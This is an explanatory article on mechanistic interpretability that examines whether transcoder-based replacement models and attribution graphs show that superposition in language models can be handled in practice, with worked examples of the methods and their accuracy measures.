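# Replacement models and attribution graphs as evidence that superposition can be handled in practice

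## Superposition and the claim that it is now an engineering problem

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by studying its internal parts as well as its behaviour. It now focuses mainly on large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers design the training procedure, but the resulting computation depends on billions of numbers that training adjusts without anyone specifying what each one is for.

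For several years, researchers regarded superposition as the main obstacle to understanding neural networks. A network in superposition stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving the concepts overlapping directions. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced computations inside one of the company's production Claude models. They swapped part of the model for a more readable substitute, called a replacement model, and drew attribution graphs, which show how tokens and the substitute's parts affect one another and the output on a single prompt. Their success raises the question of whether superposition is still the main obstacle to understanding these networks.

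### Neurons and what they respond to

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Nearly all current models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention carries information from one token position to another, and then an MLP works on each position separately. Both add their results to the residual stream, a running sum of vectors that every layer reads from.

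The neurons are in the MLP layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes it through a simple nonlinear function. The standard choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The layer then multiplies each neuron's output by a fixed vector and adds the results to the stream.

If every neuron stood for one concept, a researcher could label the neurons one by one and use the labels to follow the computation. Some neurons in image-recognition networks do stand for one concept, but such neurons are rare in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call a neuron like this polysemantic. Its value on a given token is nearly useless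 on its own, because any of several unrelated things could have produced it.

### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition is the leading explanation. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard demonstration, using very small networks trained to compress a list of feature values into fewer numbers and then recover the list. A feature in this toy setting is a property that an input may or may not have, whereas in work on real models it is a learned unit, active on few inputs, that is meant to stand for one concept. The network computes h = Wx to compress the list x, and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) to recover it. Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature.

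Suppose a network stores three equally important features in two dimensions, with b set to zero. If the features are rarely active, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with three arrows of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another. Their coordinates are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, the network projects the stored point onto that feature's arrow. If only feature 1 is on, at strength 1, its reading is 1. The other two readings are −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees, and the ReLU turns both into zero. So the network recovers all three values perfectly from two numbers.

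When features 1 and 2 are both on, each reads 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half of what it should be, and feature 3 reads −1, which is discarded. When all three are on, the arrows cancel and the stored point is (0, 0), the same as for an empty input.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often features are active together. If each of the three is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, then about 99 in 100 of the inputs with any active feature have exactly one, and the errors hardly matter. If each is active half the time, only three in seven of those inputs have exactly one. The networks trained by Elhage and colleagues showed this pattern. When features were always active, the networks gave each of the most important ones its own dimension and dropped the rest. As features became sparser, the networks stored more of them. The ReLU is essential because it removes the readings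 of −0.5, which would otherwise stay in the output as errors. A purely linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

Language seems well suited to superposition, because most concepts are absent from most text. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, such as the researchers themselves, whose names presumably appear less than once in a million tokens.

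The triangle also shows why neurons become polysemantic. If the two dimensions are two neurons, the first takes the value 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for features 2 and 3, while the second takes 0, 0.87 and −0.87 for the three features. Rotating the triangle does not help, since three features cannot each have their own neuron when there are only two. In a layer with thousands of neurons and many times more features, each neuron helps store many of them.

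Polysemanticity does not imply superposition, however, as Bricken and colleagues show with a small example. A model has one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally likely contexts, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly in A and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. The same team trained networks in which only one neuron could fire at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found polysemantic neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, accordingly treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis not yet established.

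### Undoing it with a dictionary

If a layer does store its features as overlapping directions, the natural remedy is to find the directions. Sparse dictionary learning attempts this. It approximates each vector of neuron activations as a fixed offset plus a weighted sum of directions,

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … ,

with many more directions than neurons and nearly all the weights f equal to zero on any given token. The full set of learned features is the dictionary.

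Without further assumptions, the problem has no unique answer because it has more unknowns than equations. In the triangle, the three arrows add up to zero, so the point (1, 0) could be feature 1 at strength 1, feature 1 at strength 2 with both of the others at strength 1, or any number of other combinations. We can choose the first combination only by assuming that few features are active at once.

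The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a network with one wide hidden layer. Its encoder computes each feature's strength as a ReLU of a weighted sum of the neuron activations. Its decoder reconstructs the activations by multiplying each feature's direction by its strength and adding the results. Training penalises the squared error of the reconstruction and the sum of the strengths, and the second penalty pushes most strengths to zero.

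Bricken and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder instead of a more powerful method partly because they worried that a stronger method could recover features the model itself has no access to. In the triangle example, when features 1 and 2 are both on, a search for the sparsest mixture returns strengths of exactly 1 and 1, whereas the network's own reading is 0.5 for each. A sparse autoencoder is built much like an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the model at telling overlapping features apart.

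They applied it to the 512 neurons of a single-layer transformer, using 8 billion samples of the neurons' activity, and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features. One feature responds to Hebrew script, but the researchers found no neuron with Hebrew among its strongest examples. One of the researchers then rated 162 features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which, on a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, and the median sample from a feature scored 12. The sample was small and the rater had worked on the paper, but these limitations probably don't account for such a large gap.

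The team also measured how much of the MLP layer's contribution the features captured. Replacing the layer's true activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction did 21% as much damage to the model's predictions as deleting the layer, so the features recovered 79% of its contribution. A run with 131,072 features and a weaker sparsity penalty recovered 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues advise treating both figures with considerable caution, because they expect each further percent to require more features than the last.

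### The claim of October 2023

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and a senior author of this work, wrote that month that superposition had become "primarily an engineering problem". Anthropic's announcement, *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, was broader and more tentative. It said that, for the first time, the team felt the next primary obstacle to interpreting large language models was "engineering rather than science". It named scaling the method up to frontier models as the next challenge.

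This was a forecast from one small model, and scaling was a real problem. Bricken and colleagues calculated that a dictionary with 100 features per neuron, for one MLP layer of 10,000 neurons, would need about 20 billion parameters and could cost more to train than the model under study. The forecast held up fairly well on scaling. In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reported in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that more than 30 million features had been found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model. He also guessed that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more, which would make 30 million at most about 3% of the total.

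The other gap was in explaining computation, and more engineering of the same kind would not obviously close it. In a one-layer model, a feature acts almost directly on the scores for the next token, so a researcher can read its effect from the weights. In a deep model, the effect passes through further MLP layers, each with its own nonlinearities. A dictionary for every layer lists the features present at each stage but doesn't show how one stage produces the next. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the whole family of methods for decomposing the activations that go into and come out of a network's mechanisms, but not the mechanisms themselves.

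Superposition can affect a network's calculations as well as the values it stores. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Without superposition, each feature takes two neurons, one for positive inputs and one for negative, so 40 neurons should handle 20 features. When the features were sparse enough, the network handled more features than it had neurons by using the same neurons for several calculations, despite the interference this caused. Reverse-engineering such a layer therefore requires separating the calculations as well as the stored values. The replacement models of 2025 attempt to do this, since their features learn to imitate what MLP layers do and not just what they contain.

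The 2023 paper was more guarded than the slogan. It acknowledged that attention might have its own superposition problem, which could become a bottleneck later. It also said that even if sparse autoencoders solved superposition completely, at least one more fundamental barrier would remain, that of getting from millions of microscopic facts to an understanding of the whole. In July 2024, Olah published a note titled "The Next Five Hurdles" in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*.

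### What "tractable" could mean

Calling superposition tractable can mean very different things. The most modest meaning is that researchers can extract readable units from a layer whose neurons are unreadable. There is good evidence for this, from the one-layer model up to Claude 3 Sonnet, although Barez and colleagues caution that many extracted features may be illusory or play no causal part in what the model does.

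A further claim is that these units account for the model's behaviour, so that the model would behave much the same if it ran on them alone. A dictionary of readable features can fall well short of this. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which OpenAI researchers inserted a dictionary of 16 million features into GPT-4, and the model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

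The most ambitious meaning is that superposition is no longer the binding constraint, the obstacle whose removal would now most extend what researchers can understand. This claim compares obstacles, so either it or the claim about behaviour could be true without the other. Superposition might be only half solved and still not be the binding constraint, because something else, such as attention, limits researchers first. Or researchers might have dealt with nearly all of it and still be limited mainly by what is left, because it contains the rare features they most want to see.

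None of these meets the 2022 definition of "solving superposition" from Elhage and colleagues, which was having a way to enumerate every feature in a model. They wanted a complete list because only that supports a statement such as "no feature for deception takes part in this kind of calculation". 3% of the concepts is far short of a complete list, so the case for handling superposition in practice has to rest on something weaker.

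### The argument in four premises

The best case that replacement models have moved superposition out of the way runs as follows.

1. The replacement accounts for enough of the original model's behaviour.
2. Its features, and the links between them, are the ones the original model uses.
3. Its success depended on undoing superposition.
4. What still fails, fails for other reasons.

If all four hold, superposition is no longer the binding constraint. Each can fail separately, and each answers to a different kind of evidence.

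Researchers can partly measure whether the replacement accounts for enough of the model's computation. It would count against the premise if the model's predictions got much worse when the replacement took over, if much of the influence on an output flowed through the part of the computation that the replacement fails to reconstruct, or if the method worked only on prompts researchers had picked because it worked on them. How much is enough also depends on the purpose, since explaining how a model completed one sentence takes far less coverage than ruling out a behaviour altogether.

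A replacement model could match the original's outputs but compute them differently, much as a table of products gives the same answers as long multiplication. Training rewards matching outputs, regardless of how the replacement produces them. Researchers can test for this by changing a feature, using the replacement to predict the downstream effects, then making the same change in the original model and comparing the results. Systematic disagreement would undermine the second premise, as would evidence that the features reflect the training text more than the model. Bricken and colleagues checked for the latter in 2023 by randomly shuffling their model's weights and learning a new dictionary from the shuffled model. Most of the features they could interpret in that dictionary responded to a single token, which suggests that the richer features in the trained model came from the model itself.

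The third premise is easy to overlook because dictionary methods grew out of the theory of superposition, and people tend to credit their successes to it. But a method's success does not prove the theory that motivated it. According to Barez and colleagues, dictionary learning can recover interpretable features even where there is no superposition. The most damaging evidence would be that ordinary neurons, traced with the same methods, give explanations about as compact and accurate as features do. Researchers would then have succeeded at tracing computations but learned little about superposition.

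Testing the last premise requires diagnosing the failures. Superposition would still be an obstacle if the missing part of the computation consisted of rare features that a larger dictionary would catch, or if attention were hard to analyze because its features are spread over many attention heads (the units that run in parallel within an attention layer), as MLP features are spread over neurons. The premise gains support if the failures persist as dictionaries grow, or if they also occur in networks without superposition.

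## How replacement models and attribution graphs are built

The four premises all concern one method, which *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. Nine months earlier, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) presented the core of the method, a way to calculate how much one feature contributes to another, and applied it to models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Circuit Tracing* added features that span several layers and an explicit account of what the features fail to capture.

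### Why a transcoder and not an autoencoder

Autoencoder features on either side of an MLP layer are hard to connect, because the layer's nonlinear neurons make the effect of one feature on another depend on what else is active. For example, a neuron might compute ReLU(p + q − 1), where p and q are the strengths of two incoming features. Raising p from 0 to 1 leaves the output at 0 if q is 0 but raises it from 0 to 1 if q is 1, so no single number describes the effect of p.

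Researchers can still measure one feature's effect on another for a single input, by changing the first and watching the second. Dunefsky and colleagues objected that the result may not carry over to other inputs. For example, if a feature for Polish surnames switches on a later feature in one sentence, researchers can't tell from that sentence alone whether English surnames would do the same, or whether the Polish feature is active in other sentences where the later one isn't.

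A transcoder gets around the problem by covering the whole layer. It has the same parts as a sparse autoencoder but a different training target. Instead of reconstructing its own input, it takes in the MLP layer's input and predicts the layer's output, so it has to learn an approximation of what the layer does. (Dunefsky and colleagues credit the idea to two earlier groups who had proposed it without exploring it.)

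The nonlinearity doesn't go away. Each transcoder feature has its own, which acts after the feature has added up its inputs. But between the output of one feature and the sum that goes into the next, there is now only addition and multiplication by fixed numbers. For two features at the same token position, in different layers, the direct contribution of the earlier to the later is

(activation of the earlier feature) × (its decoder direction · the later feature's encoder direction).

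The dot product depends only on the trained weights, so only the activation varies with the input. Dunefsky and colleagues could therefore learn something about a feature without looking at any text. For one feature in GPT-2 small, they took the dot product of its encoder direction with the vector for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature presumably responds to Polish and similar surnames.

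Switching from autoencoders to transcoders doesn't seem to reduce quality much. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random transcoder features and 50 random autoencoder features from a 410-million-parameter model, without knowing which were which. They judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features interpretable, a difference too small to be meaningful with samples of this size. *DifFRACT* (2026) contains a stricter comparison, in an image generator, between transcoders and autoencoders that differed only in their training objective. At the same sparsity, the transcoders were about as accurate as the autoencoders or slightly more accurate in all six settings.

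### Features that write to many layers

Using a separate transcoder for each layer tends to produce repetitive explanations. In many models the vectors in the residual stream grow from layer to layer, so information written early shrinks relative to the rest of the stream unless later layers write it again. Each repetition then gets its own feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step path made up entirely of features for Copenhagen.

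They addressed this with the cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and has a separate decoder for the MLP output of that layer and every later one. With this design, features in layer 1 replaced the whole Copenhagen chain. On a capital-city analogy prompt, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps long, compared with 3.7 for per-layer transcoders. Shorter paths are easier to read, but if the original model repeats a computation across layers, the cross-layer transcoder hides that repetition.

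In symbols, let xₖ be the residual stream at layer k. The activations of the features that read there are

aₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖ xₖ),

where Eₖ is the encoder matrix, with one row per feature. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise turns it into zero. The prediction for the MLP output at layer k adds up contributions from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

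ŷₖ = D₁ₖ a₁ + D₂ₖ a₂ + … + Dₖₖ aₖ.

Here Dⱼₖ is the decoder matrix from the features of layer j to the output of layer k. All the layers train together, to minimize

Σₖ ‖ŷₖ − yₖ‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(c ‖dᵢ‖ aᵢ).

The first term of the loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the true MLP output yₖ, summed over layers. The second is a penalty on feature activity, summed over every feature i in every layer. Here aᵢ is the feature's activation, ‖dᵢ‖ is the norm of its concatenated decoder vectors, λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy, and c sets how soon the penalty levels off.

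The tanh function rises almost in a straight line, then flattens out just below 1. Its value is 0.995 at 3 and 0.99999 at 6, so doubling the strength of a strongly active feature adds almost nothing to the penalty. Under the older penalty on the sum of strengths, that feature's contribution would have doubled. The new penalty comes closer to counting how many features are on, which is what matters for a readable explanation. It includes the decoder length because otherwise the network could halve every activation, double every decoder, and get the same output with a smaller penalty.

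Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active on any one token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token.

The extra decoders add many parameters. The research model has MLPs in 17 of its layers, so a feature in the first of them needs 17 decoder vectors and a feature in the last needs one, for an average of nine. Ameisen and colleagues found that the cross-layer design still did as well as per-layer transcoders or better for the same training compute, because it needed far fewer features. In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic and four other organizations, reported much the same for GPT-2 when the two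 kinds of transcoder had roughly equal numbers of parameters. The cross-layer version generally did better, but the researchers described the per-layer results as not dramatically worse.

### Three models that are easy to confuse

The method involves three different models, and a claim about one of them may not hold for another.

| | Source of MLP outputs | Attention patterns and normalization | Agreement with the original |
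|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Neurons | Computed as it runs | |
| Replacement model | Features alone | Computed as it runs | Approximate, on any prompt |
| Local replacement model | Features plus stored errors | Copied from the original's run | Exact, on one prompt |

The replacement model can run on any text. It computes the features that read from each MLP layer's input and replaces each layer's output with the output predicted from the features. Attention runs as usual. The transcoder was trained only on the original model's activations, so once the first prediction is slightly off, every later feature reads from a residual stream containing errors that were absent from training. These errors compound, and even the best replacement for the research model predicts the same next token as the original only about half the time.

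To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record all attention patterns, normalization factors and MLP outputs. They also run the transcoder on the recorded activations and, at each layer and token position, subtract its prediction from the true output to get the error. If the true output is (2.0, −1.0) and the transcoder predicts (1.5, −0.8), the error is (0.5, −0.2). The local replacement model adds this error back as a constant and reuses the recorded attention patterns and normalization factors, so all its activations and output scores match the original model's exactly.

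The local replacement model would match the original even if its features explained nothing, so the match is not evidence that anyone has understood the computation. If a transcoder's features never activated and it always predicted zero, the stored errors would equal the full MLP outputs, and the local replacement model would still reproduce the original perfectly. The same would be true of random features. Better evidence comes from how much of the computation the errors had to supply, and from whether the two models still agree after someone makes the same change inside both. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point and can differ from it elsewhere.

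### Nodes and edges

An attribution graph is a map of the local replacement model. It has four types of node:

- token nodes, one for each token of the prompt
- feature nodes, one for each feature active at a given position
- error nodes, which hold the stored errors
- output nodes, for the most likely next tokens.

Edges run from tokens, features and errors to later features and the outputs. Error nodes have only outgoing edges, since nothing in the graph explains them.

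The weight of an edge from a source feature s to a target t is

A = a × w,

where a is the activation of s and w is the virtual weight between the two, the amount by which the target's input rises when s rises by one unit. The target's input is the sum it receives before its nonlinearity, called its pre-activation. The weight is called virtual because no single parameter in the original model contains it. It adds up every route from the source's decoders to the target's encoder, whether straight along the residual stream or by way of attention heads, so long as the route doesn't pass through another feature.

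These routes are linear only because the local model freezes attention and normalization. An attention head multiplies the vector at each earlier position by a fixed matrix, then outputs a weighted sum of the results. The weights depend on the residual stream, so in the original model, strengthening a feature at the word "Dallas" changes what the head copies from that word and may also change how strongly the head attends to it. With the weight frozen at 0.7, doubling the feature doubles what it contributes through that head. But the graph then leaves out why the head attended to "Dallas".

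Normalization divides a vector by a measure of its overall size. Dividing (3, 4) by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8). Dividing (6, 8) by its length, 10, gives the same result, so doubling the vector has no effect here. If the divisor is instead frozen at 5, doubling the vector doubles the result.

Once everything between features is linear, the edges into a feature add up exactly to its pre-activation. Suppose a feature T has three inputs:

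| Source | Activation × virtual weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Feature P | 4 × 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Feature Q | 2 × −0.3 | −0.6 |
| An error node | | 0.8 |
| Pre-activation of T | | 2.2 |

The error node has no activation, and its contribution is the projection of the stored error onto T's encoder direction. If T's threshold is 1, T is active with a strength of 2.2. According to the table, switching off P would leave T with a pre-activation of 0.2, which is below the threshold, so T should be inactive. This holds by construction in the local replacement model but is a hypothesis about the original model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, describes everything that the graphs suggest as hypotheses.

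Computing the edges takes one backward pass through the original model for each target node. The pass computes gradients as in training, except that the software blocks them from flowing through the MLPs, the attention patterns and the normalization factors. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, point out that the edge weights are exact, whereas earlier gradient-based methods for linking autoencoder features estimated them.

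Multiplying by the activation also keeps one effect of superposition out of the graph. Millions of features share the residual stream, so their directions overlap, and Ameisen and colleagues found large virtual weights between features that were never active together in their data. These weights are interference, and they make it hard to read the replacement model's general wiring from its weights. They don't appear in a graph of one prompt, because at least one of the two features is inactive and so has no node. The interference remains in the weights, and the method avoids it by limiting each graph to a single prompt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues wrote in the joint post of August 2025 that a graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but not, directly, how it computes x + y.

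### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Most of them barely affect the output, and Ameisen and colleagues remove them in two stages.

They first convert each node's incoming edges into shares. For T, the absolute contributions are 2.0, 0.6 and 0.8, which add up to 3.4, so P has a share of 0.59, Q of 0.18 and the error node of 0.24. A path's strength is the product of the shares along it. If T in turn supplies half of an output node's input, the path from P through T to that output has a strength of about 0.29. A node's influence is the sum over all its paths to the outputs. With the shares in a matrix A, the sum is

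B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

in which A covers paths of one step, A² paths of two steps, and so on. I is the identity matrix.

Ameisen and colleagues then rank the nodes by influence and keep the top ones that together account for 80% of the total. They do the same for the remaining edges, with a cutoff of 98%. The pruned graph typically has about a tenth as many nodes and a five-hundredth as many edges as the original. They call their choice of cutoffs arbitrary. On one prompt about an acronym, the default node cutoff of 80% kept 55 nodes, while a cutoff of 95% kept 236.

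Because influence is calculated from absolute values, two features can both count as influential even if their effects cancel. For example, one might add 2.0 to a target while the other subtracts 2.0. This is reasonable for someone who wants to know what would happen if either feature were missing, but it means that influence differs from net effect.

Pruning and training both make graphs sparse, and they are partly interchangeable. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared different combinations of the two on GPT-2. For a given final graph size, they captured the most computation by training transcoders with roughly five to ten times as many active features as they wanted to keep, then pruning the rest.

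### Labels and supernodes

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the final step is manual. Researchers label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly and checking which output tokens it promotes. They then merge features that play the same role on the prompt into a supernode.

Ameisen and colleagues demonstrate this with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". Three features are active on the word "Digital", each responding to the word in different contexts or with different capitalization. Only the word's first letter matters here, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so the researchers merge them into one supernode. After similar mergers, the diagram shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote each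 word's first letter, and from there to features that promote "DAG". "National" has hardly any influence. The researchers suspect that it acts mainly by affecting where the model attends, which the graph can't show.

The edge between two supernodes is the average input that the target's members receive from the source group, with more weight given to members that get most of their input from outside their own group. Researchers have no fixed rule for grouping features. They may group features that activate in similar contexts, promote similar outputs or have similar edges, depending on the point they want to make. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering and found no method that covered all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce the labour, but Hanna and colleagues, writing the same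 month, still called the work highly manual.

Feature labels can also be wrong. In their study of addition, Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature represented sums ending in 5, when it actually detects a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They found the mistake because they could check the feature on every possible sum of two-digit numbers. A feature labelled "harmful request" can't be checked exhaustively like this.

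Some of the merged features are also polysemantic. The supernode for Michael Jordan, in a graph for a prompt about his sport, includes such features, one of which responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan. Ameisen and colleagues included that feature because the relevant part of its meaning fitted the prompt. This is a sensible way to read a graph, but it weakens the claim that the dictionary has separated the model's concepts, because the researcher does some of the separating, using the prompt as a guide. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues limited the room for wishful grouping by fixing their labels and supernodes before they measured the effects of any perturbation.

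### Tools for other researchers

Anthropic's transcoders for Claude are not public, but outsiders can apply the method to open models. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), two participants in its fellowship program, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, developed the open-source library circuit-tracer, released on 29 May 2025. The library computes, prunes and displays attribution graphs, and lets users change features in the original model to test hypotheses drawn from a graph. People can also use it without writing code on the website Neuronpedia, where users had generated more than 7,000 graphs by August 2025.

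The first release of the circuit-tracer library supported two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, with per-layer transcoders. According to Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, version 0.2.0 added cross-layer transcoders that August. By November the library could handle models of up to 14 billion parameters. The 2026 PyPI listing for *circuit-tracer* includes OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS, with a cross-layer transcoder, and Google's Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters, with per-layer transcoders. Most of the larger open models listed have only per-layer transcoders, so results on them don't directly test the cross-layer design that Anthropic used on Haiku.

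Circuit-tracer doesn't train transcoders, and training them takes the most compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU, and that one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours. The non-profit lab EleutherAI released a training library for groups with few GPUs. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) later published another in *CLT-Forge* and used it to train a cross-layer transcoder with about a million features on Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100s. The recorded activations for that run would have filled about 20 terabytes, but compression reduced them to about 4.

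Others have since adapted the method. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that take images as well as text. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), which relies on circuit-tracer, compares attribution graphs before and after a fact stored in the model is edited, such as changing the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. Neuronpedia can also generate graphs with tools from the research group OpenMOSS, whose replacement models replace the attention layers as well as the MLPs with readable parts, according to Neuronpedia (2026).

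## How much of a model's behaviour the replacement explains

The first premise is that the replacement accounts for enough of the original model's behaviour. Researchers have measured this by how often the two models predict the same next token, how closely the features reproduce each MLP layer's output, how much of an attribution graph leads back to the prompt rather than to errors, and how often the researchers learned anything from a graph. The results range from about 25% to nearly 99%, mostly because these are measures of different things, taken on different models and prompts.

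### Predicting the same next token

The most direct test is to run the replacement model on its own, with no stored errors, and check whether its top-ranked token matches the original model's. Using their largest dictionary, Ameisen and colleagues found a match about 50% of the time for the 18-layer research model, which is the figure given earlier. Smaller dictionaries and per-layer transcoders matched less often.

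The prompts came from a public collection of text, and the researchers kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The confidence limit makes the test harder by removing tokens that almost any model would get right. Requiring a correct prediction probably makes it easier by removing many cases where the original model split its probability among several candidates. Ordinary text has many easy tokens, so agreement on it is probably above 50%, but the published figure doesn't show by how much.

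Agreement is also all or nothing. Suppose the original gives "summer" a probability of 41% and "year" 40%, while the replacement gives "summer" 40% and "year" 41%. The replacement fails, although the two models nearly agree. If the original gives "summer" 79% and the replacement gives it only 30%, the replacement passes as long as no other token gets more than 30%.

The text of *Circuit Tracing* gives no equivalent figure for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues instead report how well Haiku's transcoder reconstructs the MLP outputs, and it does considerably worse than the research model's.

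### Reproducing each layer's output

Reconstruction error measures how far a transcoder's prediction of an MLP layer's output is from the true output. In the earlier example, the true output was (2.0, −1.0) and the prediction was (1.5, −0.8). The squared error is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29 and the squared length of the output is 5, so the relative error is 5.8%. Researchers often subtract the average output before calculating the denominator, which makes the result the share of variance the transcoder leaves unexplained.

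Ameisen and colleagues report these averages for their largest dictionaries:

| Model | Features in the dictionary | Active features per token | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

Haiku's dictionary has three times as many features, and nearly three times as many are active on a typical token, yet its relative error is almost twice as large (21.7% versus 11.5%). If these percentages are ratios of squared lengths, as in the example, they make the errors look smaller than they are. A relative error of 11.5% means the error vector is about a third as long as the output (√0.115 ≈ 0.34), and 21.7% means it is nearly half as long.

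The average error of 11.5% comes from an easier test than the next-token comparison. The transcoder receives the original model's activations at every layer, so its errors can't compound. The average error can therefore be this low even though the replacement model agrees with the original on only half the tokens.

An average over layers can also hide large differences between them. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers. A version with the same number of active features at every layer left about 5 to 12% of the variance unexplained in the first few layers, more than 40% in layers 15 to 19, and less than 4% in the last layer. When the transcoder could divide its active features unevenly among the layers, many of them moved to the middle. This reduced the unexplained variance in layers 15 to 19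 by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points, and the average over all layers was still 27%.

Ameisen and colleagues found that more abstract features, as opposed to features for particular input or output words, are common in the middle layers. If their own dictionaries have a similar profile, the averages for the research model and Haiku overstate how well the features cover the part of the computation that researchers most want to understand.

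### Tracing influence back to the prompt

Two scores measure how much of an attribution graph the errors account for. Both use the same input shares as pruning.

Every path of influence traced back from the output ends at a token or an error node, and the replacement score is the share of influence that ends at tokens. The completeness score is the average share of each node's direct input that does not come from error nodes, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output.

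For example, suppose an output takes 0.8 of its input from a feature F and 0.2 from an error. F takes half its input from a token and half from a second error. There are three paths to the output:

| Where the path starts | Strength |
|---|---|
| Token, through F | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Second error, through F | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 |
| First error, directly | 0.2 |

The replacement score is 0.4. For completeness, the output node has a weight of 1 and gets 0.8 of its input from something other than an error. F has a weight of 0.8, its influence on the output, and gets 0.5 of its input from something other than an error. The average over the two nodes that receive input is

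(1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.8) = 1.2 / 1.8 ≈ 0.67.

The completeness score is higher because it counts everything feature F passes to the output as explained, even though half of F's own input is unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues therefore describe it as giving more partial credit.

The gap between the completeness and replacement scores grows as paths get longer. In a simple chain where every node takes 90% of its input from the node before it and 10% from an error node, completeness stays at 0.9 at any chain length. The replacement score falls from 0.9 after one step to 0.81 after two and 0.59 after five.

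*Circuit-Diff* shows that the completeness score can fall only slightly when a transcoder stops fitting the model. The study edited one fact in a model but kept using the transcoder from before the edit. On prompts about the edited fact, the replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3, while completeness fell by only about 0.06. Neither score changed much on prompts about other facts. A completeness score of 0.9 is therefore weak evidence that anyone can follow the computation from input to output.

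#### One graph and the averages

Ameisen and colleagues report a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80 for one example graph, made with the cross-layer transcoder on the research model. The graph is for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". They plot the average scores over 260 prompts but don't print the values. They found that switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores more than anything else, and that larger dictionaries brought large but diminishing gains.

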